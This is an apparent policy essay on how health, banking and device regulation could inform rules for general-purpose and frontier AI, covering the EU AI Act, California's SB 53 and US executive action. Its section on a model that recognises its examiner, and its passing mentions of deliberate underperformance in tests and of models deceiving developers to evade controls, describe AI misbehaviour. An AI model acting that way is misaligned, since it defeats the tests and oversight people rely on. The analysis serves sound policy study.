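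| Product | Rule it may avoid | What keeps it outside | Law that may still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that reads uploaded records | HIPAA | The patient supplies the records | Federal Trade Commission rules, state privacy law |
| Wellness advice from a glucose sensor | FDA review before sale | It claims to support a healthy lifestyle | Law against deceptive claims |
| General model that answers medical questions | Device law | A disclaimer of medical purpose | Private lawsuits, state chatbot laws |
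| Insulin advice for a doctor to approve | Device law | A professional can review its basis | Malpractice law, and HIPAA for the records |
| Payment-plan agent | Model risk guidance | It is generative or agentic AI | Lending and consumer protection law |

Disclaimers seem to last longest where regulators look for them. A study reported by EMARKETER found that 26% of AI answers to medical queries carried a warning in 2022, but only 1% in 2025. The study didn't count advice to consult a doctor as a warning, so the models may still have been giving it. Even so, a company can say on its website that it doesn't provide diagnoses while its chatbot answers patients without a caveat.

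Adding a doctor can have a similar effect. If an insulin app's maker routes the advice through a doctor and displays the sources, the app may qualify for the decision-support exclusion. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a paper on AI misdiagnosis in children, argues that language models can't meet the exclusion's condition on independent review. A citation may be real and still not support the claim, which the doctor would discover only by reading the original. A doctor with 30 seconds for each patient won't do that, so the app could qualify for the exclusion without the doctor's involvement protecting the patient much.

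### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no general power over banks, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies that HIPAA doesn't cover. Its Health Breach Notification Rule requires apps that hold personal health records to tell users when data leaks or the company shares it without permission. In 2023 GoodRx, a drug discount service, paid $1.5 million under this rule after sharing users' health information with advertisers. The rule would probably also cover a chatbot that stores uploaded records.

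Neither power requires a company to show that its medical advice is correct before launch. Deception law punishes false claims, so a company that advertises its accuracy takes a bigger legal risk than one that claims nothing, as Pieces found in Texas.

State laws regulate more of what the software does. Washington's My Health My Data Act limits the collection and sharing of health data outside HIPAA and lets consumers sue. Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy in 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. California forbids AI systems to imply that they are licensed health professionals. The Illinois and California laws directly regulate behaviour, and a tester could check the California requirement by asking a chatbot whether it is a doctor.

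People can also sue. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a wrongful death case against Character.AI to proceed. A 14-year-old had used the company's chatbot heavily before dying by suicide. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case leaves no ruling on what the chatbot should have done.

The Petrie-Flom Center article counts more than 200 state AI statutes in 48 states, most of them narrow. Some may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order authorising the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

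## What could general AI policy borrow, and what should it avoid?

Lawsuits and state laws cover only some of the AI systems that fall outside HIPAA, bank supervision and device law. Researchers, companies and politicians have therefore proposed rules for general-purpose models, whatever customers use them for. Many of these proposals copy an existing regulator.

### An FDA for AI

The FDA is the most popular model. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. *Certified Safe* (2024) compares AI developers, whose safety tests were then voluntary, with drug companies before that law. It recommends *approval regulation*,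 under which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has accepted the results of experiments on it.

The proposed scheme follows the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The regulator would then check the results and set conditions on the model's use.

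*Certified Safe* supports the FAA's approach by citing American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths since 2010. That figure excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing and certified the aircraft without fully understanding the software that contributed to both crashes. A regulator of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) would probably depend on developers' expertise at least as much as the FAA did on Boeing's.

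Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that the product to be approved is hard to define, that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, and that many companies share the work of building and using a model. They don't rule out approval regulation, and they expect better tests and experience with other AI rules to help. Their doubts seem justified for now. In 1937 the company could have run an existing toxicity test but didn't, whereas nobody has a test that reliable for many of the harms people fear from frontier AI.

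*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) argues that proposed AI rules often don't fit the harm they are meant to prevent. If the fear is that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, restricting laboratory materials might do more good than licensing models. The paper supports this partly by showing that Wikipedia offered information similar to what chatbots provided in 2023, which is weak evidence about current models. But it still makes sense to ask whether another control would work better.

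Licensing AI models also raises practical problems. The FDA's median review time for a standard drug application was 10.1 months in 2018, and AI companies now release new models every few months. A licensing agency would have to decide which updates were large enough to need a new licence. It would also have to hire people who could judge the applications, and its requirements might favour large companies that could afford to meet them.

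Another difficulty is that an American court might treat a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system.

The FDA's approach is also changing. According to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, American and British device regulators spoke in October 2026 about developing frameworks better suited to generative AI. A government that copied the present device rules would be adopting rules that regulators are already trying to improve.

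### Bank reviewers and medical licences

Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022) proposes that AI developers adopt a structure common in banks. The staff who build a product manage its risks, a separate risk team oversees their work, and internal auditors check both.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, assess which bank practices carry over to AI agents. They conclude that inventories, lines of defence and reviews of a system's design do. Effective challenge and monitoring carry over only partly, because attackers adapt and models change. Capital doesn't carry over at all, because money held in reserve can cover bad loans but can't make leaked medical records private again.

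They therefore argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm, and give a mathematical proof. The proof assumes that human review can't intercept the irreversible action, so it doesn't show how often a reviewer could intercept it in practice. Relying on prevention is still sensible for an action such as sending a payment that can't be reversed.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes adding continuous software checks to financial firms' validation, some running beside each model and others across the firm, at the regulator and at independent auditors. This would help because an annual review can't keep up with a model that changes monthly. But if the checking software used the same foundation model as the agents it checked, it might miss the same mistakes, which is one reason to follow the paper's advice to use varied components.

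A third group of proposals treats AI more like a doctor. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a House bill, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had authorised the product. In 2025, Bressman, Shachar and colleagues asked in *JAMA Internal Medicine* whether it was time to license clinical AI as a practitioner. The competency tests in the FDA's 2026 discussion paper use part of the same idea.

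A medical licence suits a general-purpose system better than a device authorisation does, because it covers a wide range of work and normally follows a period of supervised practice. But suspending a model used by hundreds of hospitals would disrupt all of them at once, whereas suspending a doctor stops one person from practising, so a medical board might hesitate to suspend a model.

### Which parts would transfer?

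The OCC suggests that a bank write down what an agent may do. Such permitted-use boundaries work because the bank knows the agent's job and controls its access to other systems. The developer of a general-purpose model often knows neither the job nor the systems involved. Guha and colleagues call such models "taskless" and contrast them with cars, whose crash tests imitate common accidents. A developer can forbid some uses, such as making weapons, but the model or a filter has to detect them, because removing a model's access to a database doesn't stop it from writing a dangerous paragraph. The company that deploys the model should therefore have the main responsibility for permitted-use boundaries. General policy could require them for high-risk agents in any sector, and require developers to supply the access controls needed to enforce them.

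**Effective challenge** is the best candidate to borrow, because critics with competence, incentive and influence can be useful even when nobody knows all of a model's purposes. JPMorgan's reviewers showed that a separate department isn't enough. At an AI developer, the critics would need the authority to delay a release, pay that didn't depend on the launch date, and a way to reach an outside regulator if managers overruled them.

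Competence would be harder to secure, since many of the people best able to find a frontier model's faults work for the company that built it. A review just before public release could also be too late to prevent unsanctioned use inside the company, which *Certified Safe* lists as an enforcement problem. With open-weight models, nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

The FDA can authorise a device maker's change plan in advance because the maker can describe the change and test it against a fixed intended use. An AI developer can't predict everything its next model will be able to do, but it could commit in advance to the tests it will run and to what it will do if the model fails. Guha and colleagues suggest that developers register their tests, data and measures before they start, as in clinical trials, which would make it harder to run twenty tests and publish only the best five.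 Like a change plan, this would hold developers to tests chosen in advance, but it wouldn't offer the main attraction of a change plan for companies, which is permission to release the next version without another review.

**Ranking by consequence and autonomy.** A bank can rank an agent because it knows what the agent will be allowed to do. Nagaraj and Lee express the idea as a formula adapted from credit risk:

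expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × number of people or systems affected

If each step has a chance *h* of going wrong, the probability of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is:

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 20 steps before a person checks its work has about a 2% chance of causing harm, and one that takes 200 has about an 18% chance. Under the formula, the risk rises slightly less than in proportion to the number of steps, although Nagaraj and Lee say it rises more than in proportion. They also warn against multiplying average values to estimate expected loss, because a successful attack can make harmful actions more likely, harder to reverse and wider in reach all at once. In their simulated example, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the estimate from multiplying averages.

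A general-purpose model has no single value for any of these terms, because the same model may draft emails for one customer and adjust insulin pumps for another. If a regulator classified models by their worst plausible use, every frontier model would be in the highest-risk category.

Ranking each use separately can miss failures that many users share. Suppose 1,000 clinics each run an agent with a 1% chance of a serious fault this year. If the agents use different models and fail independently, about 10 clinics will have a fault, and the number will rarely exceed 20. If they all use one model and any fault would come from that model, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 clinics will have it at once. In both cases each clinic's risk is 1% and the average number of clinics with a fault is 10, so no clinic's own risk ranking would show the difference. Someone has to check how many clinics,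 and how many users in other sectors, depend on the same model.

**Mandatory incident reporting.** An incident report is useful when somebody notices the harm, connects it to the product and knows which version was running. With medical devices, people often miss the harm or don't connect it to the device. Guha and colleagues add that without a register of AI systems, a regulator can't tell whether two reports concern the same system. An AI developer that hosts its own model has an advantage over most device makers, because it may hold logs of what the model did. But the developer sees only the conversation. If a patient asks a model about insulin and later needs emergency care, it is the hospital that sees the harm. General AI policy could borrow mandatory reporting if it applied to both the developer and the hospital, and if every report named the model version.

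### Failures that general policy could repeat

HIPAA's desk audits show that a regulator can collect policies without learning what happens in practice. A law that makes AI developers publish safety policies could have the same problem. To avoid it, the regulator would need test results or samples of real conduct, and the right to repeat some of the tests.

A human reviewer may also provide little real oversight. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, questioned the value of a human in the loop and suggested that overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They have a point, because an executive can hire more reviewers or withdraw the agent, while a clerk with 30 seconds for each case can do neither. But naming an accountable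 executive doesn't ensure oversight any more than naming a reviewer does. A regulator would learn more by asking how many cases each reviewer handles and how often they overrule the AI. It could also plant some known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

A company can influence whether device law applies to its product by carefully choosing what it claims the product is for. Companies can also design around technical thresholds. Guha and colleagues recall that Nvidia responded to US export limits by designing slower chips that fell just below them. They warn that a developer could similarly alter a model to fail the test that would bring it under regulation, while keeping the ability being tested. Basing the rules on *foreseeable* use would cover too much, because almost any use of a general model is foreseeable. A more workable trigger would be evidence that many people actually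 use the product for a regulated purpose, such as adjusting their medicine.

When ignoring guidance has no consequences, as with the 2026 bank guidance, a company that finds validation expensive has less reason to do it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI, arguing that it contained the framework for a workable system but didn't make it mandatory.

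Finally, technology can outgrow a definition, as it did with the 2011 bank guidance's definition of a model. Frontier AI policy often uses the amount of computing power used in training as a test. A threshold based on that could also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from smaller models. The threshold can also be too high from the start. *Certified Safe* noted in 2024 that the federal reporting threshold then in force did not cover any existing model. Lawmakers can reduce these problems by letting an agency revise the threshold regularly and add models that fall below it.

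### A model that may recognise its examiner

Rules for one sector can rely on assumptions that can't be made in general alignment policy, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend across all their uses. The maker of an insulin app knows what the app is for, and doctors can measure the harm from a wrong dose in the patient's blood. A conventional tumour-detection program gives the same answer whether or not a regulator is watching.

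If an AI system has no known purpose, a tester has no fixed standard for a correct answer. Harm is also difficult to add up. Nagaraj and Lee point out that there is no defensible way to convert a leaked customer record into a sum of money or a breach of the law. For the most extreme harms, such as a model escaping human control and causing a disaster, there is no past frequency from which to estimate their likelihood.

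Losing the third assumption may do the most damage. Nagaraj and Lee find no equivalent in banking for a system that detects a test and behaves differently because of it. If a model always behaves safely when it detects a test, only the tests it didn't detect are evidence about ordinary use, just as only unseen cases count when a benchmark is contaminated. But testers usually don't know how many tests the model detected, so they can't correct the failure rate they report. If it detected all of them, the results set no upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

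Doctors also know when they are being examined, so medical regulators rely on supervised practice, patient records and complaints as well. Here, clinicians are a more useful comparison than devices. An AI regulator could likewise give more weight to logs of real use, and to limits that hold however the model behaves. But a senior doctor can usually judge a junior doctor's work, whereas supervision of AI will reveal less as models take on work that their supervisors can't easily check.

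### The case for leaving it to each sector

Even a general-purpose model is put to particular uses. A hospital installs an agent to suggest doses, and a bank installs one to arrange payment plans. Both know the agent's purpose, can measure at least some of the harm, and can limit what the agent is able to do even if it behaves differently in testing than in use. Sector regulators can therefore demand safe conduct without first solving the general problem of alignment. They also have relevant expertise and staff. Guha and colleagues think a single AI licensing agency would struggle to use these without duplicating the regulators' work. Harker makes a similar argument for bank examiners.

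This argument is persuasive for the hospital and the bank, and most of what this kind of AI does for them needs no new general law. The argument is weaker for a consumer chatbot that one user asks about insulin, a divorce and a tax return. Criminals who use a model to attack computers have no sector regulator, and neither does an AI company that uses a powerful model only for its own research.

Sector regulators also have trouble reaching the foundation model's developer, so whether customers are told about updates depends on their contracts. General rules could require developers to give all business customers advance notice of changes, tell them about known faults and keep the old version available long enough for them to test the new one. Developers could do this without knowing what each customer uses the model for. These duties wouldn't prevent a catastrophe, so a government worried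 about that would still need separate rules for the most capable models.

### Washington, Brussels and Sacramento

The United States has the least settled system. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to share frontier models with federal evaluators. According to the Hoover Institution, the order forbids reading it as authority for compulsory licensing, and it replaced a more ambitious draft that President Trump had withdrawn. Later that month the government ordered a halt to foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the resulting arrangement licensing in practice. The government had not published the framework by October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

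Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, had already objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and accountability in the courts. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw the halt as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable system. These objections are strong because the government has taken on something like the FDA's power to hold up a product but hasn't published criteria for getting permission.

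Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, and would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company said it would rewrite that part.

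The reported provisions include only one of the five candidates for borrowing, a form of outside challenge. The bill reverses the burden of proof in device law, where the manufacturer has to show that a high-risk product is safe before selling it. A court hearing would protect developers from arbitrary decisions. But the government would have to prove that a disaster was imminent, possibly before anyone outside the company had used the model much.

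The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must give technical information to companies that build on their models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice describes in more detail what developers should do, including guarding against models that deliberately underperform in tests.

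California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because they write their own frameworks, they can make compliance easier by writing vague ones. More unusually, developers must also report some incidents in which a model deceives them to get around controls, other than in tests designed to provoke such deception.

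| Element | US access framework | EU rules | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted-use boundaries | None known | Developers describe intended tasks and acceptable uses to companies that build on the model | None |
| Effective challenge | Federal evaluators may test models before release | The code expects independent outside evaluation in many cases | Developers disclose how they use outside evaluators, but needn't use any |
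| Changes authorised in advance | None known | None | None; a substantially changed model needs a new public report |
| Ranking by consequence and autonomy | Unclear, because the text is unpublished | Mainly by computing power, though the Commission can add other models | By computing power and company revenue |
| Incident reporting | None known | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
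| Power to stop a release | Export controls, in one case | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | None |

Suppose a supplier updates its model overnight, the new version confuses two units of blood glucose, and patients at ten hospitals receive too much insulin. European law might require the supplier to report a serious incident if it learned that a patient had died or suffered serious harm. California's law probably would not, because it requires reports only of catastrophes, loss of control and a few other extreme events. Neither law clearly requires the supplier to warn the hospitals before updating the model.
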